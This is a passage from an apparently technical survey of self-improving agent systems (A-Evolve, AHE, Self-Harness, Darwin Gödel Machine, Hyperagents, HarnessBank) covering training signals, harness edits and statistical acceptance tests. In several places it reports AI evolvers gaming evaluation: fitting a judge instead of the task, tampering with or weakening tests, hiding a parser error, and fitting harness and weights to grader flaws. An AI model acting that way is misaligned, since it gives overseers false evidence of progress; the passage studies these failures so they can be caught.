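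The system converts the labels to +1 and −1 and rescales them relative to other attempts. It rescales the outcome scores separately, so that neither signal swamps the other. If aₜ is the rescaled label of step t and o is the rescaled outcome of the attempt, the reward for each step is

rₜ = α·aₜ, plus o if t is the last step.

The credit for a step is the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

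Aₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Suppose an agent succeeds in three steps labeled GOOD, BAD and GOOD. Let o = 1 and α = 0.1, and let the rescaled labels be 0.8 for GOOD and −1.2 for BAD. The three rewards are 0.08, −0.12 and 1.08, so the credits are 1.04, 0.96 and 1.08. The unhelpful middle step still gets positive credit because the attempt succeeded, but less than the other two.

These small differences sped up training. With the 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, training with step credit reached 90% of ordinary training's best score in 40 updates, while ordinary training took 90 updates to reach the same level. On BFCL v3, they took 20 and 60 updates, respectively.

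Weighting the labels too heavily helped early in training but hurt later. With the weight α set to 0.3, the agent reached 45% on AppWorld after 20 updates, compared with 28% for ordinary training. But it finished at 43%, compared with 55% for ordinary training. Agents trained with α at 0.1 and 0.2 finished at about 59%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a high α trains the agent to satisfy the judge instead of completing the task.

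#### Results

The main results below are average success rates over eight attempts per task, which is equivalent to pass@1.

| What the system used | AppWorld, 7B model | BFCL v3, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL v3, 14B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 1.8% | 29.8% | 18.0% | 41.6% |
| Self-questioning | 23.2% | 49.0% | 44.3% | 60.3% |
| Self-questioning and self-navigating | 26.3% | 53.3% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
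| Self-questioning and self-attributing | 25.7% | 56.8% | 47.8% | 64.9% |
| All three | 32.4% | 57.9% | 48.7% | 66.5% |

Most of the gain came from having any tasks to train on. For the 7B model, generated tasks were nearly as good as the benchmarks' own training tasks, averaging 36.1% across the two benchmarks compared with 37.5%. The gap was larger for the 14B model, which averaged 52.3% with generated tasks and 57.4% with the benchmarks' own. Mixing both kinds worked best, averaging 43.6% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 14B model, so it is better to add generated tasks to existing real ones than to replace them.

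Training on one benchmark's tasks didn't always help on another. The 7B model trained on BFCL v3 tasks scored 1.2% on AppWorld, slightly below its untrained score. The 14B model did better, scoring 56.0% on BFCL v3 after training on AppWorld tasks, compared with 60.3% after training for BFCL v3 itself.

### Agent0: a task-setter and a solver that improve together

AgentEvolver's task-writing model stays the same while the solver improves, so its tasks may eventually become too easy. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains the task-writing model as well as the solver. It starts with two copies of the same model and no external training data. One copy writes problems, mostly in mathematics, and the other solves them using a tool that runs Python code.

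In each round, the task-setter trains first. For every problem it writes, the solver produces ten answers. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the main part of the task-setter's reward is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is highest, at 1, when half of the answers agree. It falls to 0.2 if nine out of ten agree and to 0 if all of them do. The task-setter also earns a bonus when the solver runs code on a problem, and loses reward when its problems closely resemble others in the same batch.

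The system then freezes the task-setter, has it write a large pool of problems, and keeps those with p between 0.3 and 0.8. The solver trains on these problems, treating its own most common answer to each as correct.

This last step is the weakest part of the design. If five of the ten answers are 12, three are 15 and two are 9, and the correct answer is 15, the training rewards the solver for answering 12. Problems with around 50% agreement are useful for learning, but their majority answers are less reliable. Xia and colleagues therefore give less weight to problems with low agreement, but allow larger updates on them so that the solver can still learn unusual solutions. Together, these changes raised the final mathematics score from 56.2% to 58.2%.

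Qwen3-8B-Base with the code tool averaged 53.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, and 55.1%, 56.5% and 58.2% after successive rounds of training. The overall average, which also includes three general reasoning benchmarks, rose from 36.7% to 42.1%. Three rounds are too few to show how long such a loop can keep improving.

The problems also seem to have become harder. The solver from the first round passed 64.0% of the first round's problems, 58.5% of the second's and 51.0% of the third's. The average number of tool calls per problem rose from 1.65 to 2.60. The pass rate could also fall if more of the answer labels were wrong, so this is only moderate evidence that the problems got harder.

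Training on a poor curriculum left the solver worse at mathematics than no training. The original model scored 49.2%, even without the code tool. The trained solver averaged 46.8% when Xia and colleagues left the task-setter untrained, 47.9% when they removed the penalty for repetition, and 48.7% when they removed the bonus for using tools.

### Comparing costs, repairs and failures

| | Generated tools | Generated training tasks |
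| --- | --- | --- |
| What remains afterwards | Readable files | Changed weights |
| Main cost | Model calls to write and test each tool, then a small cost per use | Many attempts at every task, model calls to write and grade tasks, and GPU time |
| Access required | Any model that can call tools | The model's weights |
| How to undo a change | Delete the file or restore an old version | Go back to a saved copy of the weights |
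| Common failures | Unused tools, duplicates, and picking the wrong tool | Tasks that are too easy, unsolvable or wrongly graded |

Zhai and colleagues ran their experiments on eight A100 GPUs, which is modest for a research group but far more than writing a few functions requires. Shi and colleagues estimate that several earlier projects each spent about $10,000 to $20,000 on reinforcement learning to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with code. By their estimate, Youtu-Agent can extract written lessons from 100 practice problems for about $18, without changing the model's weights. These lessons raised the score of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025.

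However, the two prices are not directly comparable, because the expensive training produced a much larger improvement, raising a weak model's AIME 2024 score from 29.6% to as much as 67.0%. The lessons were also text rather than tools, though generating tools also costs money through model calls.

Tools are also easier to repair individually than training tasks. If the log parser is wrong, an engineer can restore the old version, check whatever else calls it, and leave the other tools alone. Removing a bad practice task from the training set doesn't change weights already trained on it, so the engineer has to go back to weights saved before that training and repeat everything else. This makes it worth saving the weights often and recording which tasks were used between saves.

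The two approaches also need different checks. Usage counts reveal unused tools, and running similar tools on the same inputs can reveal duplicates that a comparison of descriptions would miss. Generated code also has to run in isolation, since it may be unsafe. For training tasks, the solver's own results are a good first check. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the solver learns nothing from it, as with Memory-R1. Such tasks mostly waste money. Wrongly graded tasks are more dangerous, because the solver learns the wrong behaviour from them and its training score may rise as it does. When a program can check the result, as in AppWorld, that check is a better basis for training than a majority vote.

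### SIA: changing the harness and the weights

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in one system. Its evolver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the solver's trajectories and scores, then either rewrites the harness or starts a round of training. If it starts training, it also picks the training method. The solver is the open model gpt-oss-120b, and training changes only a small set of weights added to it, known as a LoRA adapter.

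Hebbar and colleagues tested SIA on three tasks. The first, LawBench, is to identify the right criminal charge, out of 191, for a Chinese court case. The second is to write fast GPU code for an operation used in predicting protein structures. The third is to restore missing values in measurements of gene activity in single cells. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | First harness | After harness edits | After harness edits and training |
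| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LawBench accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Chip code, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Gene activity, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

On all three tasks, the evolver began with harness edits and switched to training when progress stalled. On the chip task, harness edits achieved little, while training cut the running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds, below the previous record of 1,161. This is good evidence that training can still help after one evolver runs out of useful harness edits. But Hebbar and colleagues didn't test training alone, so their results don't show how much the harness edits contributed to the final scores.

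During training on LawBench, the solver wrote classification programs, and the system scored them on the same test cases that produced the final figure of 70.1%. That figure therefore doesn't measure how well the agent would do on new cases.

The improvement in the gene-activity result came from two lines of code that round the restored values to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The model wrote these lines after training, and the harness edits had not produced them. Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gives a model knowledge that no harness edit can supply, but anyone could now put these two lines in a tool and use them with the original weights. When training leads a model to write useful code, it makes sense to save that code as a tool and test whether the new weights are still necessary.

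Hebbar and colleagues also warn about using one grader for both kinds of change. The harness edits favour whatever the current model can exploit in the grader, and the model then trains on attempts made through that harness. The model and harness can end up fitted to each other and to the grader's flaws, so that their high scores collapse if either one changes. Testing the new weights with the old harness, and the old weights with the new harness, would show how much each depends on the other, but checking whether the agent has improved requires tasks and a grader that were not used for either kind of change.

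## One evolver that can edit every part

SIA's evolver chose between changing the harness and changing the weights. When the weights are fixed, a unified evolver still has to choose which parts of the harness to edit. Meta-Harness leaves this decision to a coding agent, while A-Evolve divides it into explicit steps.

### A-Evolve's registries and phases

Lin and colleagues divide A-Evolve's artifacts into three registries:

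Sₜ = {Kₜ, Tₜ, Vₜ}

- The knowledge registry K holds text and structured data, such as descriptions of file formats, workflows and worked examples. Each entry has its own address and version history, so the evolver can replace one and leave the rest alone.
- The tool registry T holds the solver's tools and their tests. The evolver can call the tools too, to replay a failure or try an edge case.
- The validation registry V holds unit tests, regression tests and optional requests for human review, which decide whether an edit goes in.

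The evolver may also edit V. It would have to do so for the log reader, because the existing tests don't cover the new format. But an evolver that can edit tests can also make them easier to pass, and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* lists tampering with the evaluator among the recurring failures of such systems.

In the solve phase, the solver can read the registries but not change them, and the system saves each trajectory. The evolve phase is separate, with its own compute budget, and starts once enough evidence has built up. It consists of four functions:

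gₜ = Diagnose(τ₁, …, τₜ, Sₜ)

pₜ = Plan(gₜ, Sₜ)

Δₜ = Update(pₜ, Sₜ)

cₜ = Verify(Δₜ, Vₜ)

In the version that Lin and colleagues tested, they work like this:

1. *Diagnose* reads trajectories in batches of ten, tries to separate chance errors from lasting gaps, and states a goal g, such as making the parser accept the new nesting.
2. *Plan* turns the goal into an ordered list of edits p. It has to choose from a fixed set of operations, such as creating a tool or changing a knowledge entry, so it can't respond with general advice.
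3. *Update* carries out the plan. It writes tools as Python modules, skills as written procedures and facts as structured data, all under version control.
4. *Verify* accepts or rejects the result.

The framework's basic edit operations are add, patch, refactor and prune. Besides patching the log reader's parser, the evolver might refactor two similar parsers into one without changing what they do, and prune a note that is no longer true. The system logs where each edit came from so an engineer can trace and undo it.

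### Repeated 401 errors on AppWorld

An AppWorld agent logs in to an app, receives an access token, and must include that token in later calls. If it doesn't, the app returns error 401, "Unauthorized". Claude Haiku 4.5 kept omitting the token. The evolver searched the trajectories and found 401 errors in 18 of 20 training tasks, a pattern that a single failure would not have revealed.

It planned four edits:

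- a tool, `manage_auth_token`, that stores the token and adds it to later calls
- a tool, `discover_api_spec`, that looks up how to call an app's functions
- a skill describing the login procedure
- a skill telling the solver to look up a function before calling it

The last skill tells the solver to call `discover_api_spec`, so that tool has to exist first. The skill also helped with wrongly guessed parameter names, such as `email` where the app expected `username`. These errors fell from eight per trajectory to less than one.

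Lin and colleagues describe one test task in which the agent had to reply to Christopher with the film recommendations from a note. With Agent Workflow Memory, the agent took 29 steps and passed 88% of the task's checks. It spent six steps reading documentation, five on 401 errors and more reading, and another twelve logging in and finding the note. With A-Evolve's artifacts, it retrieved the login skill, logged in to both apps, read the note and sent the message, passing every check in 8 steps. The stored token explains only part of the reduction in steps, because the agent also had an evolved tool for analysing the request.

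After 50 training tasks, A-Evolve had written 16 skills, 4 tools and 4 knowledge entries. Agent Workflow Memory had produced one long file that included login details and note numbers from old tasks.

### How much A-Evolve gained

The experiment used 50 AppWorld tasks for learning and 50 others for testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the evolver for all five solvers. The baselines were APE, which searches for a better prompt, and Agent Workflow Memory. All methods had the same compute limits. The table shows the share of test tasks solved.

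| Solver | Unaided | APE | Agent Workflow Memory | A-Evolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 30% | 46% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 52% | 52% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 80% | 88% | 90% |

Each task is worth two points, so Sonnet 4.5 solved only two more tasks with A-Evolve than without it, and one more than with Agent Workflow Memory. It passed a slightly smaller share of the individual checks with A-Evolve than with Agent Workflow Memory (96.5% against 97.3%). Haiku 4.5 solved 16 more tasks with A-Evolve than unaided, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 13 more. Both gains are too large to be explained by chance. Haiku's lead of nine tasks over Agent Workflow Memory is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples.

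The experiment is good evidence that A-Evolve helps weaker solvers, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of editing several kinds of artifact. A-Evolve also diagnoses failures across batches and rejects broken edits, which the baselines don't do. A version of A-Evolve restricted to knowledge entries would have been a fairer comparison. Lin and colleagues also propose an "evolution-scaling hypothesis", that agents adapt better when developers use more computation to evolve them.

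### What each function contributes

Lin and colleagues removed parts of the evolver one at a time, using Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as solvers. Every removal lowered the results, though the solvers still did better with each reduced version than they did unaided.

- Without diagnosis, the evolver patched symptoms. In one case it wrapped a crashing parser in code that hid the error.
- Without tools for searching across trajectories, it fixed one-off errors and missed patterns like the 401s.
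- Without planning, it produced no working tools and no structured skills. It tried to write a skill before the tool it relied on existed, or invented the tool's inputs, and the edits failed verification.
- Without verification, it added two broken tools, and the solver wasted steps calling them. This removal did the most damage.

The last ablation result supports rejecting broken edits, but it doesn't show how much A-Evolve would gain from also rejecting edits that don't help. The framework describes verification with regression tests and human review, but according to the appendix, the verifier in the experiment checks only that code parses, that files have the right format, and that tools run in isolation. An edit can pass these checks without being useful. For example, a log parser that reads `timing.queue_ms` instead of `timing.total_ms` would pass all three and report the wrong latency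 on every task.

### Agentic Harness Engineering: edits with predictions

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a different research group's system for coding agents, does compare each edit with its results. Lin and colleagues store seven kinds of component as separate files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, long-term memory, settings for subagents, and middleware, which is code that runs between the steps of the agent's loop and can change what the model sees or does. The seed harness has only a short prompt and a tool for running shell commands, so nearly everything else in the final harness comes from the evolver.

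In each round, the solver attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 twice. A debugging agent writes a report on each task and an overview of them all, which the evolver reads before making any edits. For each edit, the evolver must record the failures that prompted it, their suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. After the next round, the system compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that didn't work. The evolver cannot write to the grader, the logs or the model's settings.

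If the same kind of failure persists after two rounds of fixes to one kind of component, the evolver is also instructed to undo those fixes and try a different kind. A method that edits only one artifact can't make this switch.

GPT-5.4 filled every role. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised pass@1 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Starting from the same seed, ACE reached 68.9% and Training-Free GRPO reached 72.3%, while OpenAI's hand-built Codex harness scored 71.9%. AHE's gain is 13 more successes in 178 attempts. The 77.0% is the best of several noisy scores on the tasks the evolver learned from, so it probably overstates the real improvement.

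On SWE-bench Verified, which the evolver had not seen, the final harness scored 75.6% and the seed harness 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500. The final harness used 12% fewer tokens. It also raised other models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2, with the largest gain, 10.1 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but these were the same 89 tasks the harness had been evolved on.

#### Which components carried the gain

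Lin and colleagues also put single components from the final harness back into the seed:

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Seed with evolved memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Seed with evolved tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Seed with evolved middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| Seed with evolved prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| Full AHE harness | 77.0% | 53.3% |

Memory alone, which consists of 12 lessons, scores within 1.7 points of the full harness overall and beats it by 10 points on the hard tasks. The three components that help add 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points when tested separately. These gains sum to 11.1 points, but the three components and the prompt together add only 7.3. According to Lin and colleagues, the memory, middleware and prompt all make the agent recheck its work before finishing, and on long tasks the repeated checks use up steps it needs.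 The prompt's 79 lines of rules also depend on the other components, which may be why the prompt lowers the score when used alone.

The 12 lessons came from a run in which the tools, middleware and prompt were also changing. Nobody evolved the memory alone from the seed, so the results don't show that a memory-only evolver would have done nearly as well.

The evolver could usually give a good reason for an edit, but it was much better at predicting which tasks the edit would fix than which it would make worse. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% improved, about five times the rate for random guesses. It foresaw only 11.1% of the tasks that got worse, compared with 5.4% for random guesses.

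### Self-Harness: small edits by the solver's own model

A-Evolve used Sonnet 4.5 to improve weaker solvers. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver's own model to propose the edits, because a stronger model may be unavailable or may incorrectly identify how another model fails.

The first stage, weakness mining, gives each failed trajectory a signature with three parts: what the grader rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general mechanism behind it. The system groups failures only if all three match. For example, two tasks might both time out, one because the agent repeated a failing command and the other because it started a huge download. Grouping by the grader's result alone would put them together, although they need different edits.

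The model then reads the groups, examples of behaviour to preserve, and summaries of earlier edits. It proposes several different edits, each as small as possible and aimed at one mechanism. It may skip a group if the task seems too hard for the model or no editable part could help.

The acceptance test runs each edited harness on two sets of tasks. The model sees failures from the first set but never sees the second. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts the edit only if

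Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

The system therefore rejects an edit that gains five passes on one set but loses one on the other. If it accepts several edits, it merges them. The published algorithm has no acceptance test for the merged harness, so two edits that help separately could interfere with each other.

Zhang and colleagues call the second set "held-out". The table gives pass rates on it before and after evolution.

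| Solver | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

These tasks helped determine which edits to keep, so they are not held out in the usual sense, and the scores are likely to be somewhat too high. The acceptance rule also makes a fall in either score unlikely, so it means little that all nine went up. The size of the gains is more informative. GLM-5's rise of 36.7 points on 90 AppWorld tasks is hard to explain by selection alone. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with only 21 tasks run twice, in which case the three gains are nine, six and six more passes in 42 attempts.

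Zhang and colleagues let the model change tools, skills, memory and subagents, but the edits it kept for MiniMax and Qwen on Terminal-Bench were mostly written instructions. MiniMax's harness gained advice to create the required output file early and a setting that prompts the agent to change course after 50 tool messages. Qwen's gained middleware that responds to tool errors with a reminder to create any missing file. In one task, the original Qwen agent repeatedly failed to edit a script, then deleted it and stopped. With the new harness, it rebuilt the script and left a correct output file. Code controls when the reminder appears, much as Recuris's invocation policy controls when a skill appears.

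### Editing the editor

None of these systems edits the evolver's own procedure. A coding agent can in principle edit that too, since its harness is code.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent that has a shell and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive and proposes a new feature based on that agent's failures. The agent then adds the feature to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system can therefore return to an agent that looked unpromising at first. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that had scored worse than their parents.

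With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified that also guided the search. The agent had learned to replace single strings in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. One run took about two weeks. Versions that had no archive, or that used a fixed agent to make every edit, scored lower.

A later analysis by He found that selection alone could explain the gain, which casts doubt on how well the system directed its edits. The final agent may still be better than the starting one. After evolving on SWE-bench, it scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a separate benchmark in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

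#### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine still uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn failures into instructions for the next edit. It also assumes that as an agent gets better at its tasks, it gets better at editing itself. This is plausible for coding tasks, but improving at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own Python code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the solver and the evolver in one program and let the evolver rewrite any of it, including itself. On the five-level scale of self-improving systems, this is level 4. Evaluation and the choice of parent remain outside the program. An agent with score α and n working children is chosen with a probability proportional to

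w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where m is the average of the three best scores. Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while one that scores 0.4 and has none gets 0.27. The second is more likely to be chosen, although its score is lower.

The main experiment covered two kinds of task. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agent learns on a walking task and is tested on a different goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible. The scores are medians over five runs on test tasks.

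| System | Paper review | Robotics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed evolver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting score on paper review was 0.0 because the answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 comes from correcting the format. The fixed evolver usually failed to make that correction. Its only instruction was to modify any part of the code, so it is a weak baseline. The hand-customised system also had a fixed procedure, and its scores were not significantly different from those of Hyperagents. The evidence suggests that an editable evolver can make up for a poor starting procedure, but not that it beats a well-designed fixed one.

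The best evidence that the evolver improved comes from a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues transferred the evolver and solver from agents evolved on the first two tasks, separately and together, and kept the evolver fixed for 50 rounds. The evolved evolver alone produced a gain of 0.620, the evolved solver alone 0.100, both together 0.630, and neither 0.0.

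The evolved versions had written code to track scores across generations and to store conclusions for later rounds. One stored conclusion was that a change had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers, cutting accuracy from 61% to 52%, and the next edit corrected the problem. Starting with transferred parts mattered less in longer runs. After 200 rounds with an editable evolver, agents that started with them scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

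### The arguments for and against unified editing

The simplest argument for unified editing is that any part of the harness can be at fault, and an evolver restricted to one part has to work around faults in the others. *SkillSmith* (2026), which evolves skills and tools together, points out that if the tools are fixed, every repair has to go into the skills. It can move logic in either direction, so exact, reusable steps can go into a tool while matters of judgement stay in a skill.

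Some parts also have to change together, such as the log parser and the prompt that describes its units. A-Evolve without planning failed to coordinate such edits. A single evolver can propose them as one change, while separate evolvers for tools and skills would need some way to coordinate.

However, a wider choice of edits means a larger search. Suppose a harness has seven kinds of component and the evolver can propose ten plausible edits to each. There are 70 single edits, but 2,100 ways to combine two edits to different kinds of component (21 pairs of kinds × 100 pairs of edits). AHE needed 178 attempts to evaluate one version of the harness, so it could test only a tiny fraction of these combinations. The evolver has to rely on its diagnosis to pick the right edits, and models often misdiagnose long trajectories.

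Editing several parts at once also makes it harder to tell what each edit did. If the evolver changes a tool and the prompt in the same round and the score rises by three points, each edit may have helped a little, or the tool change may have added eight points and the prompt change taken away five. Separating the two effects and any interaction between them requires testing four versions: with neither edit, with each edit alone, and with both. With four edited components, this takes 16 versions, of which AHE's ablation covered six. *AEL* (2026) argues for evolving the harness in modules and assigning credit to each, so that a change to one does not destroy progress in another. This works only to the extent that the modules are independent, and *SkillSmith* notes that even two skills that are useful separately may interfere when they share the model's context.

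How serious these objections are depends on how edits are grouped. A tool and the skill that calls it belong in one edit, because neither is useful without the other. A new tool and an unrelated prompt rule belong in separate edits, so that testing can show which one helped. Edits that pass separately still need to be tested together. In AHE, for example, memory and middleware each raised the overall score but duplicated each other's checks when combined.

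## Testing an edit before keeping it

An acceptance test determines whether a proposed edit goes into the harness. It is also the main protection against a wrong diagnosis, because an edit based on a wrong diagnosis will usually fail a good test. The table lists five kinds of test from weakest to strongest, using the log reader as the example.

| What the edit must do | What the test catches | What it misses |
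| --- | --- | --- |
| Parse and run | Syntax errors, missing files, crashes | A parser that runs but reads the wrong field |
| Fix the tasks that failed | Edits that don't affect the failure | A lucky rerun, or an answer copied into the prompt |
| Break nothing that worked | A parser that can no longer read last month's logs | Harm to anything outside the test tasks |
| Raise the score on tasks the evolver has not seen | Fixes that work only on the tasks that prompted them | Lucky scores, and habits that suit one benchmark's grader |
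| Provably obey stated rules | Any breach of those rules, even in situations nobody tried | Anything the rules leave out, including whether the edit helps |

A proof gives the firmest guarantee, but it covers less than a score does. For example, it could show that the new parser never writes to the log files, but not that the parser is useful. It therefore makes sense to run several of these tests, starting with the one that uses the fewest resources.

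As tested, A-Evolve's verifier checked little more than whether an edit ran. *VERSE* (2026), which optimises harnesses and can also extend itself, similarly loads the code it writes only after a safety check and a test run.

Rerunning the failed tasks is better, but one successful rerun is weak evidence that the edit helped. An agent that already solves a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the rerun without any edit. Requiring three passes in a row cuts that chance to 12.5%.

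Regression tests, by contrast, can reject a harmless edit by chance. If an agent solves each of 20 tasks 95% of the time, it will solve all 20 in a single run only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time, so a rule that allowed no failures would reject a harmless edit nearly two times in three. Self-Harness (Zhang et al.) compares total passes instead. A newly solved task can then make up for an unlucky failure, but it can also hide a failure the edit caused.

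*Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes graders for agents' work. The developers tested edits to the system's harness on unseen tasks by splitting their tasks into one set for finding edits, a validation set for accepting them and a final test set. Each round tried one edit and kept it only if it made the graders agree more often with the official results on the validation tasks. Only four of 32 rounds produced an edit that was kept.

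### How luck picks a winner

Validation scores are noisy, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours the lucky ones. Suppose an evolver writes 20 candidates that are all equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any given task. The system runs each candidate once on 20 validation tasks. The standard error of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.112,

or about 11 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which here is about 21 points. The winner will typically solve 14 of the 20 tasks and look like a 70% agent, but it will still solve only half of any new tasks.

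Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, recorded a drop of almost exactly this size. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on LiveCode, a programming benchmark, and it picked the best of 15 versions based on one run on 15 tasks. That version scored 73.3% when it was chosen and 53.3% when they ran it again. If all 15 versions had a true score of 53.3%, the same calculation would predict that the best one would score about 22 points higher by luck.

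The calculation assumes the agent has an even chance of solving every task. Most real task sets also contain tasks the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and these add little noise. The calculation also assumes the candidates are equally good. If some are better, the best score partly reflects real improvement, but on average it still overstates that improvement.

Running each task several times reduces the noise. In the table, "mixed" means the agent solves ten of the tasks 90% of the time and the other ten 10% of the time.

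| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of one score | Average lucky lead of the best of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 50% | 1 | 11.2 points | 20.9 points |
| All 50% | 4 | 5.6 points | 10.4 points |
| Mixed | 1 | 6.7 points | 12.5 points |
| Mixed | 4 | 3.4 points | 6.3 points |

However, repeated runs can't make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks. Running 80 different tasks once each usually shows more about how an agent will perform on new tasks than running 20 tasks four times each.

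A paired comparison removes another source of noise by running the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and measuring the difference on each one. With the mixed tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 15.8 points if the scores are treated as independent. Pairing cuts this to 9.5 points because the easy tasks are easy for both harnesses, and running each task three times with each harness cuts it further, to 5.5. Pairing would not reduce the error if both harnesses had a 50% chance of passing every task.

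### HarnessBank's significance rule

HarnessBank uses a paired comparison as its acceptance test. An evolver, Claude Opus 4.8, edits the harness of a smaller solver, Qwen3.6-27B. Each new harness has to pass three checks on a random sample of the training tasks:

1. *Validity.* The system repairs and repeats any run in which the test environment crashed, so that these crashes don't count as failures of the agent.
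2. *Activation.* Each edit includes a signal that it sends when its code runs. If the signal never appears, the edit can't have caused any change in the score, and the system discards it.
3. *Significance.* The improvement over the parent harness must be too large for chance to explain easily.

For the third check, the solver attempts each task three times with each harness. Let δᵢ be the new harness's average score on task i minus the parent's. With n tasks, and s the standard deviation of the differences,

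z = (mean of δ) / (s / √n).

The edit passes if the mean gain is positive and z is at least 1.96. Suppose the sample has 20 tasks, and each harness tries each task three times. The new harness solves six tasks one more time than the old one, solves one task one time fewer, and does equally well on the rest. The mean gain is 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.1, so z ≈ 2.03 and the edit just passes. If the new harness had done worse on two tasks instead of one, z would be about 1.45 and the edit would fail.

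If a harness passes, HarnessBank then runs it on all the training tasks. It keeps the best harness for each pairing of the part edited and the type of failure addressed, so that later edits can combine these harnesses.

A threshold of 1.96 accepts about 2.5% of edits that do nothing, so with 20 such edits there is a 40% chance that at least one is accepted. The rule is also too lenient when few results change. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, an edit that fixed four tasks and broke none would reach z = 2.18 and pass. But if four results changed purely by chance, all four would be improvements one time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

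For this reason, Luo and colleagues also kept a set of test tasks out of the whole process and scored only the final harness on them. The table gives pass@1 on those tasks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Original harness | Final harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Technical work in a terminal | 36.1% | 45.4% |
| LiveCode | Programming | 58.1% | 71.8% |
| Omni-MATH | Competition mathematics | 54.3% | 66.0% |
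| BrowseComp+ | Web research | 16.9% | 30.8% |
| GDPval | Professional work | 43.7% | 52.9% |
| AppWorld | Everyday apps | 41.3% | 56.7% |
| SWE-bench | Software bugs | 47.4% | 52.6% |

The first six gains pass the same significance rule, but the SWE-bench gain doesn't (z = 0.78) because the test set had only 26 tasks. Luo and colleagues also ran GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine on five of the benchmarks. HarnessBank made a significant gain on four, the Darwin Gödel Machine on one and GEPA on none. But the other two methods apparently used Qwen to write their edits as well as to solve the tasks, so much of HarnessBank's lead may come from using a stronger model to write its edits.

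The significance rule mainly saved computation. When Luo and colleagues removed it on Terminal-Bench 2, the search still chose the same final harness, but it added two edits with no real benefit to the collection, one of which never ran. The search also kept finding apparent progress, so it ran to the 20-round limit instead of stopping after ten.

The rule also limited the harm from a wrong diagnosis. On AppWorld, the evolver mistook a limit of the model for missing knowledge and wrote a patch. The agent failed the target task in all 24 attempts both before and after the patch, so the system rejected the patch.

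### RRSI: limiting each edit

*RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement; Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of regularisation from statistics. A model with no limit on its complexity can memorise its data, so statisticians penalise complexity. RRSI lets the evolver edit any part of the harness, but limits how much it can change at once and which changes stay.

The first limit is an edit budget that shrinks over the run. In round t of T, one candidate may combine at most bₜ separate edits:

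bₜ = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

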